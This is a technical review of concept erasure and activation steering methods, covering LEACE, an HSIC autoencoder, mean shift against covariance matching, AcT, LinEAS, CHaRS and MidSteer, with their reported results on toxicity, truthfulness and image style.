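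Akbari and colleagues repeated the rounds until neural probes scored close to chance. They tested the biographies and two tweet tasks in two settings. With task labels and a language model fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method on each dataset left probes scoring 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Without task labels and with an unmodified language model, probes still scored 8 to 12 points above chance. The comparison did not include LEOPARD.

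### A conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues criticise Obliviator's way of preserving information. Multiplying R by a very small number does not change its mutual information with X, because we can still recover R exactly. But with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, HSIC(R, X) falls towards zero. A high HSIC can therefore reflect the scale and geometry of R as well as how much information it contains. Obliviator normalises its representations, but Simai and colleagues argue that this does not generally solve the problem.

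Their own method preserves information by reconstructing the input. An encoder e turns X into a code R = e(X) of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild X from the code and the concept label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-d(e(X),C)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X),C)$$

The decoder receives the concept separately, so the code does not need to contain it. The weight λ sets the balance between reconstruction and erasure. Training uses no task labels.

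Simai and colleagues' theorem describes the ideal outcome. In the earlier notation X = f(U, C), where U is everything but the concept, it assumes that f is one-to-one and that U is independent of C. If the decoder rebuilds X exactly and the code is independent of C, then

$$I(R;X)=H(X\mid C)=H(U)$$

The first equality holds because R and C together determine X, so the code preserves everything except the concept, which is the most an eraser can keep. The second holds because X and U determine each other once C is known, and C provides no information about U.

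Because U and C are assumed to be independent, the code R = U meets both conditions. If U depends on C, then H(X | C) is smaller than H(U), and every perfect eraser must lose part of U. Simai and colleagues simulated this with a U made of three numbers, varying how strongly the concept depended on one of them. As the dependence grew, probes for the concept stayed at chance, and only that number became harder to recover from the code.

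The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the ideal code. The penalty also does not cover information about the concept in the code's length, because Simai and colleagues scale each code to length 1 before computing HSIC. They do this so that the encoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking its output.

The decoder can also steer by rebuilding X with a different concept label. Simai and colleagues prove that this gives every input its true counterpart if U also has no symmetries, meaning that no rearrangement of its values leaves its distribution unchanged. A Gaussian U violates this condition because u and −u have the same distribution. The simulation used a Gaussian U, but the steered points still came close to their true counterparts, with a mean squared error of 0.011 compared with 1.530 for no edit.

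Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator on the biographies, using representations from four language models. The table compares accuracy at predicting professions when both methods had reduced accuracy on gender to about the same level:

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
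| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserved more information about professions than Obliviator's supervised version on all four models, even though only Obliviator trained on profession labels. However, Simai and colleagues did use profession labels to choose which autoencoder run to report. They followed Akbari and colleagues' protocol, which reports the best of five training runs, judged by the trade-off between task accuracy and leakage. On BERT, Cascaded LEOPARD's profession accuracy of 65.5% (at a gender accuracy of 55.9%) is between the autoencoder's and Obliviator's, though this comparison is rough because the probes were different.

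### Defeating probes and proving independence

When a probe fails to detect a concept, a different kind of probe, or the same one trained on more data, might still detect it. Simai and colleagues therefore tried other kinds. On a version of the tweet data where the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, a four-layer neural probe identified the dialect 52.9% of the time, close to the 50.1% expected from guessing. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each code according to the most similar training codes, reached 57.3%.

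They also tested independence directly with a permutation test. The test computes HSIC between the codes and the labels, then shuffles the labels 500 times to see how large HSIC gets when there is no real dependence. It rejects independence if the original value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, which should happen in about one sample in twenty when the codes are independent of the concept.

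For each sample size, Simai and colleagues tested 20 separate samples from each of two tweet datasets. This table shows how many rejected independence:

| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either dataset | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, user mentions | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Autoencoder, sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The autoencoder reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on the first dataset and 67 on the second, but it did not make the codes independent of the dialect. The remaining traces were too weak to detect with 1,000 tweets but often detectable with 5,000.

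Even if a test never rejected independence, that would not prove independence. Akbari and colleagues note that estimating dependence from a finite sample requires assuming that the dependence has a smooth structure. Suppose group A contains only even multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 1, and group B only odd ones. A probe that reads the third decimal place identifies the group every time. But HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of σ = 1 is almost zero, because the kernel barely distinguishes neighbouring values.

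In a more extreme example, a representation is an encrypted copy of U and C together. The ideal eraser would keep U and discard C, but separating them would require breaking the encryption. Every practical probe would score at chance, and no realistic number of samples would reveal the dependence on C, yet anyone with the key could read C. An eraser without the key would have to discard U as well to be sure of removing C.

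There is no obvious reason for a trained network to encrypt gender or dialect, so the example does not rule out good erasers for the representations people use. LEACE guarantees erasure for means with the smallest change, whatever the data look like, but the example does suggest that no efficient method can do the same for whole distributions.

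## Do concepts in trained models change only the mean?

If a concept changed only the mean of the group distribution, equalising the means would erase it, and a mean shift would be the optimal transport map. Neural probes could still predict gender and dialect after LEACE, which shows that concepts in trained models often change more than the mean. It is harder to determine what form the remaining differences take and whether they affect the model's behaviour.

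### Differences in spread

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the standard deviations of Gemma-2-2B's activations differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences. After a mean shift, some coordinates of the edited group would therefore still vary too much or too little. They also say that activations in current models are mostly unimodal (their values form a single hump), and give this as a reason to fit one straight line per coordinate.

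A group can contain distinct clusters even if each coordinate has a single hump. Suppose a group consists of two equally large Gaussian clusters whose centres are half a standard deviation apart in each of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 coordinates. Two equal Gaussians merge into one hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so each coordinate shows a single hump. But across all coordinates together, the centres are 0.5 × √2304 = 24 standard deviations apart. If the coordinates vary independently within each cluster, a linear probe would almost never confuse the two. Rodríguez and colleagues also average each activation over a sentence's tokens, which can blur separate humps into one.

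### Clusters

As evidence for the clusters that CHaRS relies on, Abdullaev and colleagues plot last-token representations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, coloured by k-means cluster. They also give examples of harmful instructions that k-means sorted into coherent groups.

The plots are weak evidence because k-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests. If the data come from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the user requests two clusters, k-means splits the data at 0 and places the centres near −0.8 and 0.8. Colouring the halves differently then makes them look like separate groups.

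Half of the plots use t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close. It does not preserve larger distances or densities, so it can show separate clusters where the original data are continuous. The other plots use principal component analysis, which projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most. This projection cannot create gaps, although the colours can still suggest them.

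The coherent groups of instructions show that similar requests lie near each other, which would also be true in a continuous cloud. Even if the clusters are real, the concept could still change only the mean if it moved every cluster by the same vector.

A better-known report of clusters is about word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender from these embeddings. One method deletes the component of each gender-neutral word's vector along a gender direction, which is computed from ten pairs of gendered words. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

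Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most associated with men in the original embeddings and the 500 most associated with women, leaving out words such as "mother" that refer to a gender. They split these into two clusters with k-means and checked how well the clusters matched gender. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gender-associated words and tested it on 4,000 others:

| Method | k-means, before | k-means, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
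|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the gender direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Drop the last coordinate | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The clustering result is much better evidence than a coloured plot, because k-means was not given the gender labels that its clusters matched. Gonen and Goldberg explain that the edits change a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly change its distance from most other words. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

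However, the result does not show that gender survives once the group means match, because neither method equalised the means of the two sets of words. With two clusters, k-means draws a flat boundary, so a linear rule sorted 92.5% of the words correctly. If the means had been equal, the remaining 7.5% would have had to lie about 12 times as far from the boundary, on average, as the other words. It is much more likely that the means still differed. A direction computed from a few word pairs can miss most of the difference between the groups, but LEACE avoids this by using the labelled groups themselves.

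### Circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and the months around another. To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

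A mean shift can still change one day of the week to another when the days lie on a circle, since the difference between any two days is a vector. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week and substituted each of the other six days. Changing the context moved all seven representations together but did not rotate them around the circle. Within the plane of the circle, changing Monday to Tuesday therefore adds about the same vector in every context, as a mean shift assumes.

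No single vector can move every day to the next one, though; the correct edit is a rotation. The step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps around an evenly spaced circle add up to zero. The mean shift is therefore zero if one group contains all seven days and the other contains the days that follow them. Optimal transport also leaves every day where it is, because both groups contain the same seven points.

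Edits that match means and covariances can also fail to remove a concept when representations lie on a circle. Suppose the twelve months were evenly spaced on a perfect circle and differed in no other way. The months that open a quarter (January, April, July and October) form a square with the same centre as the circle. The other eight months have the same mean and covariance as these four. LEACE and QLEACE would leave every point unchanged, but a nonlinear probe could identify the quarter-opening months perfectly.

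Representations of the days of the week also give stronger evidence of clusters than the CHaRS plots do. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation towards the previous and next day, which suggested a continuous ring. But Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. In natural text, the representations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

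Gupta and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B around the ring at layer 2. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, but it changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28. A half-strength shift from Monday to Tuesday at an early layer may therefore create an activation that ordinary text never produces, and it does not mean "halfway through the day".

### What a model uses

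A probe can find information that the model does not use for the task at hand. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it could in principle answer by rotating around the circle of months.

When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The addition happens in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. Probes detect the circle at the word "August" in earlier layers, but they can't reliably detect it at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

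This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because changing the starting month changes the answer whether the model then rotates or adds. Only a test of the calculation itself could show that the model does not rotate around the circle.

Differences in covariance raise the same question. Consider a neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose its input is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. If the mean is 5 in both groups, the average outputs differ by less than 0.01, because the input is almost always positive. If the mean is 0 in both groups, the average outputs are 0.4 and 0.8. The same difference in spread can therefore have little effect at one neuron and a large effect at another, and it has no effect in a direction that later layers don't use.

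In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested which statistics image classifiers use. They applied the Gaussian transport map to pixels, giving images of one class the mean and covariance of another. At many points during training, they recorded how often networks assigned the edited images to the new class.

On CIFAR-10, random guessing would score 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score much less because it would predict the original class. ConvNeXt networks scored over 40% after about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, but often below 10% by the end of training. This agrees with the finding in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) that networks first classify by mean and covariance and only later use higher-order statistics.

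A trained classifier can thus distinguish images given another class's mean and covariance from real images of that class. But the later layers of a trained network may be less sensitive to the higher-order statistics of its hidden representations than the whole network is to those of images. Early layers may turn complicated patterns of pixels into simple differences between means, which would make a mean shift more effective at a later layer than on the input.

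### Why steering vectors fail on some inputs

Most steering results are averages over many inputs, which can hide failures. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as the steering strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, steering moved the preference the wrong way on almost half the questions.

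Part of this variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was A, others when it was B, and "Yes" or "No" also made a difference. Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the data used to build the vectors, so balancing alone does not solve the problem.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of questions in 36 datasets, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Steering worked better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the mean difference, and when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions. If a behaviour added the same vector to every input's activation, and the paired inputs differed in nothing else, these pairwise differences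 would all be identical.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer study of the same data, concludes that a single linear direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the unreliability, because for most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

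But the differences can scatter even when the behaviour adds the same vector δ every time, because each pair also differs in its answer letter. Suppose the difference is δ + t when A is the target answer and δ − t when B is, with t perpendicular to δ and twice as long. The t terms cancel in the average, leaving δ, but each difference has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with that average. The similarity is lower still if δ is shorter relative to t.

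Reversals may also come from the later layers. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to a small part of the steering vector that later layers are very sensitive to, in ways that vary by input. If so, matching covariances may not help, because the average displacement is still the mean difference, which includes that small part.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports more than one type of steering failure. In 30–90% of failures, depending on the task, the activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper takes to mean that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt. Another 10–27% involved high sensitivity to small changes. These shares are rough because the types come from k-means clustering.

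None of these studies shows that matching the mean and covariance would prevent the failures. Braun and colleagues did not test it and say they are unsure whether their findings apply to such methods.

### A practical test

Researchers can use labelled examples to check whether equalising the means is enough for a particular model and concept. They need one set for fitting and another for testing.

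1. On the test set, calculate how much of the squared Wasserstein distance comes from the means. The Gaussian formula gives an estimate:

$$\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B-2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}}$$

2. Equalise the means by fitting LEACE on the fitting set, since shifts that depend on the label can leak it. A linear probe should then do little better than guessing on the test set.
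3. Train a nonlinear probe on the edited fitting set and score it on the edited test set. Pont and Garth score a probe by how far it reduces the loss below that of the best constant predictor. This prevents a useless probe from looking good when one concept value is much more common than the other.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited representations, ideally those of contrastive pairs, and check whether its output still depends on the concept.

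The denominator in step 1 never exceeds the true squared distance, so the result is an upper limit on the means' share, apart from sampling error. With fewer examples than coordinates, sampling error can make two samples from the same group look far apart. Comparing two random halves of one group shows how large this error is, and projecting the data onto a few dozen principal components reduces it.

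Even when the means account for a high share of the squared distance between groups, the remaining difference can still be readable. In the earlier example with values 0 and 2, the means account for 2.56 of a squared distance of 3.2, or 80%, yet the groups were perfectly distinguishable after a mean shift.

Step 4 requires editing every token at the chosen layer, since later layers could otherwise get the concept from the unedited tokens. It also needs a control, because any large edit can disturb the output. Gupta and colleagues used random edits of the same size as their edits along the ring as a control. To test whether covariance matters, researchers can compare a mean shift with mean-and-covariance matching on the same inputs. If the outputs hardly differ, the difference in covariance that remains after the mean shift has little effect on the model.

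A nonlinear probe may detect the concept in step 3 even though the model's output no longer depends on it in step 4. In that case, equalising the means is enough to control this model on inputs like those tested, but not if someone will train a new classifier on the edited representations, because that classifier could learn to use the same information as the probe.

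## Which edit steers generative models better?

Matching spread as well as means sometimes steers a generative model slightly better than shifting the mean alone. In most experiments, though, the choice of layers and inputs to edit and the strength of the edit mattered more. Each comparison below was run by the developers of one of the methods being compared, and the language models tested date from 2019 to 2024.

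### Covariance matching on GPT-2

Singh and colleagues used both edits to make the 2019 model GPT-2 large less toxic. They fitted the edits to comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, then applied them to the model's last hidden state before each new token. For each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. The expected maximum toxicity is the score of a prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts.

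The experiments also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. To test fluency, they used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to score the continuations. The edited model's own perplexity on Wikipedia articles shows how much the edit damaged its ability to predict ordinary text.

| Edit | States edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
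|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift | Nearer the toxic mean | 0.33 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean and covariance | Nearer the toxic mean | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift | All | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance | All | 0.17 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

When both methods edited only the states nearer the toxic mean, covariance matching reduced toxicity more than mean shifting did but also made the text less fluent. A mean shift applied to every state reduced toxicity about as much as the selective covariance edit, with a similar loss of fluency. Singh and colleagues did not vary the length of the shift, so covariance matching may have done better only because it was a stronger edit.

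The last row shows that covariance matching can do damage when applied to the wrong inputs. Its matrix turns the covariance of toxic states into that of non-toxic ones, so it distorts states that were already non-toxic. Perplexity on Wikipedia more than doubled, so Singh and colleagues rejected this version. A mean shift does less damage to wrongly chosen states because it moves them all by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them.

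This experiment edits GPT-2's last hidden state, and each token's score is a linear function of that state. A mean shift therefore changes a given token's score by the same amount in every context, while covariance matching changes it by an amount that depends on the context. Because no layers follow the last hidden state, the experiment does not test how later layers respond to either edit.

Neither edit matched the best methods of the time. DExperts, which combines GPT-2's predictions with those of two extra models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2.

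### Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT

Rodríguez and colleagues compared two versions of activation transport (AcT) in 2024. Mean-AcT shifts each coordinate by the difference in means, while Linear-AcT also rescales it. Both versions used the same sentences and edited the same layers in the same order, so the comparison isolates the effect of rescaling.

For toxicity, the models continued 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. For truthfulness, Rodríguez and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is true, and MC2 is the share of its probability that falls on true answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, measures general ability. The perplexity and MMLU figures in this table are for the toxicity edits:

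| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 21.1% | 32.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% | 25.1% | 38.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% | 26.0% | 40.2% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% | 25.5% | 40.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% | 32.9% | 48.2% |
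| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% | 33.2% | 48.7% |

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT reduced toxicity equally well. Their results differed by 0.02 and 0.03 percentage points, well within the standard deviation between runs of 0.17 to 0.44 points. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT raised perplexity more. When a language model rather than the classifier judged the outputs, Mean-AcT did slightly better on Llama3-8B, with 5.6% of outputs judged toxic compared with 6.7% for Linear-AcT.

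Linear-AcT did better than Mean-AcT on truthfulness. On Gemma2-2B it scored 0.9 points higher on MC1 and 1.5 points higher on MC2, several times the standard deviation between runs. On Llama3-8B the gains were only 0.3 and 0.5 points. General ability hardly differed, with Linear-AcT at most 0.4 points lower on MMLU in these tests.

Linear-AcT also kept the text slightly more varied than Mean-AcT did. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a set of texts repeats the same phrases, was 0.130 without an edit, 0.134 with Linear-AcT and 0.140 with Mean-AcT, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.003. This agrees with the theory, since a mean shift does not correct the spread of the activations, but the effect is small.

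### A strength that needs less tuning

Linear-AcT's clearest advantage was that its best edit strength, λ, was easier to predict. Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma2-2B write about seven concepts, such as football, clouds and churches. For each concept, they fitted the edits to 700 sentences that contained it and 700 that did not, and generated 500 sentences at each value of λ. They then used a language model to check whether the concept was present.

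Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, which in theory applies the full transport map, and about 87% of its sentences contained the concept. Mean-AcT worked best near λ = 2.5. Both methods move the training average by the same amount at λ = 1, so the difference must come from Linear-AcT's rescaling.

One possible reason is that sentences about a single concept vary less than sentences about many topics. Linear-AcT would then also squeeze the activations towards the concept's mean, which would weaken the traces of other topics. A mean shift leaves those traces in place and may need to be larger to overcome them.

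Knowing the best strength in advance avoids a search, but it does not necessarily give better results than a well-tuned shift. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested the version of inference-time intervention that shifts activations along a probe's weights. At a strength of about 5, it induced the concepts about as often as Linear-AcT did, with similar perplexity. But its best strength was 8 for toxicity on Gemma2-2B, 3 for toxicity on Llama3-8B and 2 for truthfulness on both, so each new use required another search. Mean-AcT's best strength did not vary in this way. In the main toxicity and truthfulness results, it was 1 for both Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT.

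### Where AcT's lead over older methods came from

AcT clearly beat activation addition, which builds its vector from one pair of prompts and left 3.96% of Gemma2-2B's continuations toxic. Better matching of distributions can't explain this lead, because Mean-AcT beat activation addition by as much without rescaling.

Fitting the layers in sequence also explains little of the difference. Rodríguez and colleagues compared sequential fitting with fitting every layer to the unedited model. In six comparisons across both models and both versions of AcT, sequential fitting reduced the share of toxic continuations by a further 0.02 to 0.09 percentage points. These gains are too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

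The choice of layers mattered much more. With each method at its best strength, the shares of toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B were:

| Edit | Attention layers | Normalisation layers after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Probe-based shift | 0.74% | 3.08% |
| Mean-AcT | 1.06% | 0.54% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.90% | 0.56% |

On the attention layers, the probe-based shift outperformed both versions of AcT but raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.9, compared with 0.2 or less for AcT. AcT did better only when applied to the normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

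The choice of layers also mattered in the truthfulness test. With both versions of AcT, editing all of Gemma2-2B's normalisation layers, including those before each block, gave an MC1 score more than three points above the best of three other sets of layers. That difference is over three times the gain from rescaling.

How a sentence's activations were summarised had a larger effect than rescaling. Fitting Linear-AcT to the last token's activations instead of the average over all tokens reduced toxic continuations from 0.70% to 0.47%, but also reduced MMLU accuracy from 51.9% to 48.5%.

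### One layer, every layer, or all layers trained together

The experiments on LinEAS, which trains the maps for all layers together, show what happens when a mean shift edits one layer or every layer. Rodríguez and colleagues used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences to fit the edits. This table gives the share of toxic responses to 2,546 prompts written to provoke toxicity, and each edit's largest cost to MMLU on any of the four models:

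| Edit | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 7B | Largest fall in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 13.4% | 18.6% | 25.2% | – |
| Mean shift, middle layer | 23.3% | 14.0% | 19.1% | 22.3% | 3.6 points |
| Mean shift, every layer | 5.8% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 9.3% | 26.2 points |
| Probe-based shift | 18.2% | 7.2% | 15.2% | 20.7% | 0.3 points |
| Linear-AcT | 13.9% | 7.8% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 0.9 points |
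| LinEAS | 12.7% | 4.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 1.0 points |

A shift at the middle layer barely reduced toxicity. Shifts at every layer removed most of it by breaking the models. DeepSeek 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, and its MMLU score fell to that of random guessing. Rodríguez and colleagues note that random sentences are not toxic, so they do not count these results as successes.

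The likely cause is that these shifts edited the residual stream, which carries each edit forward to every later layer. The first shift closes much of the gap between the means, but each later layer still adds its full difference. Fitting the shifts in sequence would avoid this, because each layer would correct only the gap that remained. The order of fitting probably mattered less in the AcT experiments because those edits changed what each layer adds to the stream, not the stream itself.

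The table is therefore not a fair test of mean shifts against distribution matching. It lacks Mean-AcT and a version of LinEAS that learns shifts without rescaling, either of which would show how much the rescaling contributes.

LinEAS beat Linear-AcT on three of the four models. Both use one line per coordinate, so the improvement came from training the lines together or from editing different layers. Each method edited the type of layer that suited it best. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, and Linear-AcT took 16. Rodríguez and colleagues also fine-tuned each model by reinforcement learning, using the toxicity classifier as the reward. This took about ten times as long as LinEAS but left fewer toxic responses on all four models, with rates between 3.5% and 7.9%.

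Most of the edits that LinEAS learns may be unnecessary. On Qwen 7B, a penalty during training reduced the share of edited coordinates to about 1% without weakening the effect on toxicity. Perplexity and MMLU improved slightly compared with editing every coordinate.

LinEAS was also better at inducing two concepts at once. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate edits for five concepts, including night, elephants and fishing, and applied them in pairs. Both concepts appeared in 19% of sentences with the best version of LinEAS, but in only 1.3% with Linear-AcT. When only one edit was active, Linear-AcT did better, inducing the concept in 82% of sentences compared with 73% for LinEAS without a penalty. Simply asking the model to include both concepts worked 17% of the time.

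### CHaRS and the missing mean shift

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS, which moves activations by a weighted mix of shifts between clusters, with Linear-AcT. They fitted both in sequence and used 1,000 toxicity prompts:

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
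| Gemma2-2B | CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| Llama3-8B | CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all three models. It also had higher perplexity and lower MMLU scores on every model, although Abdullaev and colleagues say it did not harm general ability relative to Linear-AcT. Part of its advantage may therefore come from a stronger edit.

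Linear-AcT also did worse here than in its developers' own tests. On Llama3-8B, it removed 60% of toxic continuations here and 77% in those tests, while CHaRS removed 74%. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT removed 77% here and 87% in those tests, while CHaRS removed 82%. The two studies started from different levels of toxicity, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a better-tuned Linear-AcT might match CHaRS.

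The comparison should also include a mean shift. Makarov found that CHaRS, with the default settings of its released code, makes nearly the same edit as a mean shift. If that is also true in the toxicity experiment, then something close to a mean shift beat Linear-AcT, which would count against rescaling each coordinate. Adding Mean-AcT, fitted to the same layers and sentences, would settle the question.

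### Moving the right inputs

MidSteer, the main method of Gaintseva and colleagues, works with means but moves some inputs further than others. For a source concept and a target concept, let u₁ and u₂ be the covariances of the representation with each concept's label. The edit is

$$x'=x+(u_2-u_1)\,\frac{u_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{u_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u_1}$$

As in LEACE, the fraction is a linear estimate of how strongly an input shows the source concept. If the two concepts are equally common, the edit moves the source mean exactly onto the target mean, as a mean shift does. But it does not move inputs with an average score on the source concept, and it does not change the overall mean.

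Gaintseva and colleagues compared three methods for turning horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator: MidSteer, LEACE-Switch, and a reflection that reverses each activation's component along the mean difference. All three worked about equally well. But when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, LEACE-Switch and the reflection, unlike MidSteer, turned the motorcycle into a horse.

The change in these motorcycle images, measured by FID, was 13 for MidSteer and over 200 for the other two methods. FID applies the Gaussian formula for squared Wasserstein distance to features of two sets of images.

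They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, using prompts that were already toxic. Each method had an adjustable strength, and this table gives the results at 5, the highest setting. A separate model rated helpfulness, and a language model scored how well four unrelated concepts, such as creativity and mathematics, survived on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Edit | Toxicity score | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
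|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Projection along the mean difference | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity the most at a strength of 5, without reducing helpfulness or harming unrelated concepts. But a strength of 1 matches the means, so a strength of 5 moved toxic inputs far beyond the target mean. At a strength of 3, toxicity was higher, at 0.309. The strength that best matches the means is therefore not always the one that best changes the output.

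These results show that choosing how far to move each input can greatly improve an edit, without matching anything beyond means. They do not show that MidSteer is better than distribution matching, because the main comparisons include neither covariance matching nor transport. The projection labeled "vanilla steering" is also not a mean shift.

### Style in images

The AcT study gives some evidence that rescaling helps with artistic style. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted the edits to 2,048 image captions, with and without added style descriptions. At λ = 1, Linear-AcT raised the share of SDXL images that a classifier assigned to the chosen style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

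In some of the published examples, Mean-AcT failed to produce art nouveau or impressionism where Linear-AcT succeeded. Both versions usually removed unwanted objects, such as a gorilla or a pink elephant, on SDXL. A few chosen images are weak evidence, though. Strong edits of either kind also sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

Human judges preferred LinEAS, a later method, to Linear-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues asked ten people to choose among images edited with LinEAS, Linear-AcT and the probe-based shift. The judges chose LinEAS in 63% of 1,000 choices, although an automatic measure of style differed by only 0.01 between LinEAS and Linear-AcT.

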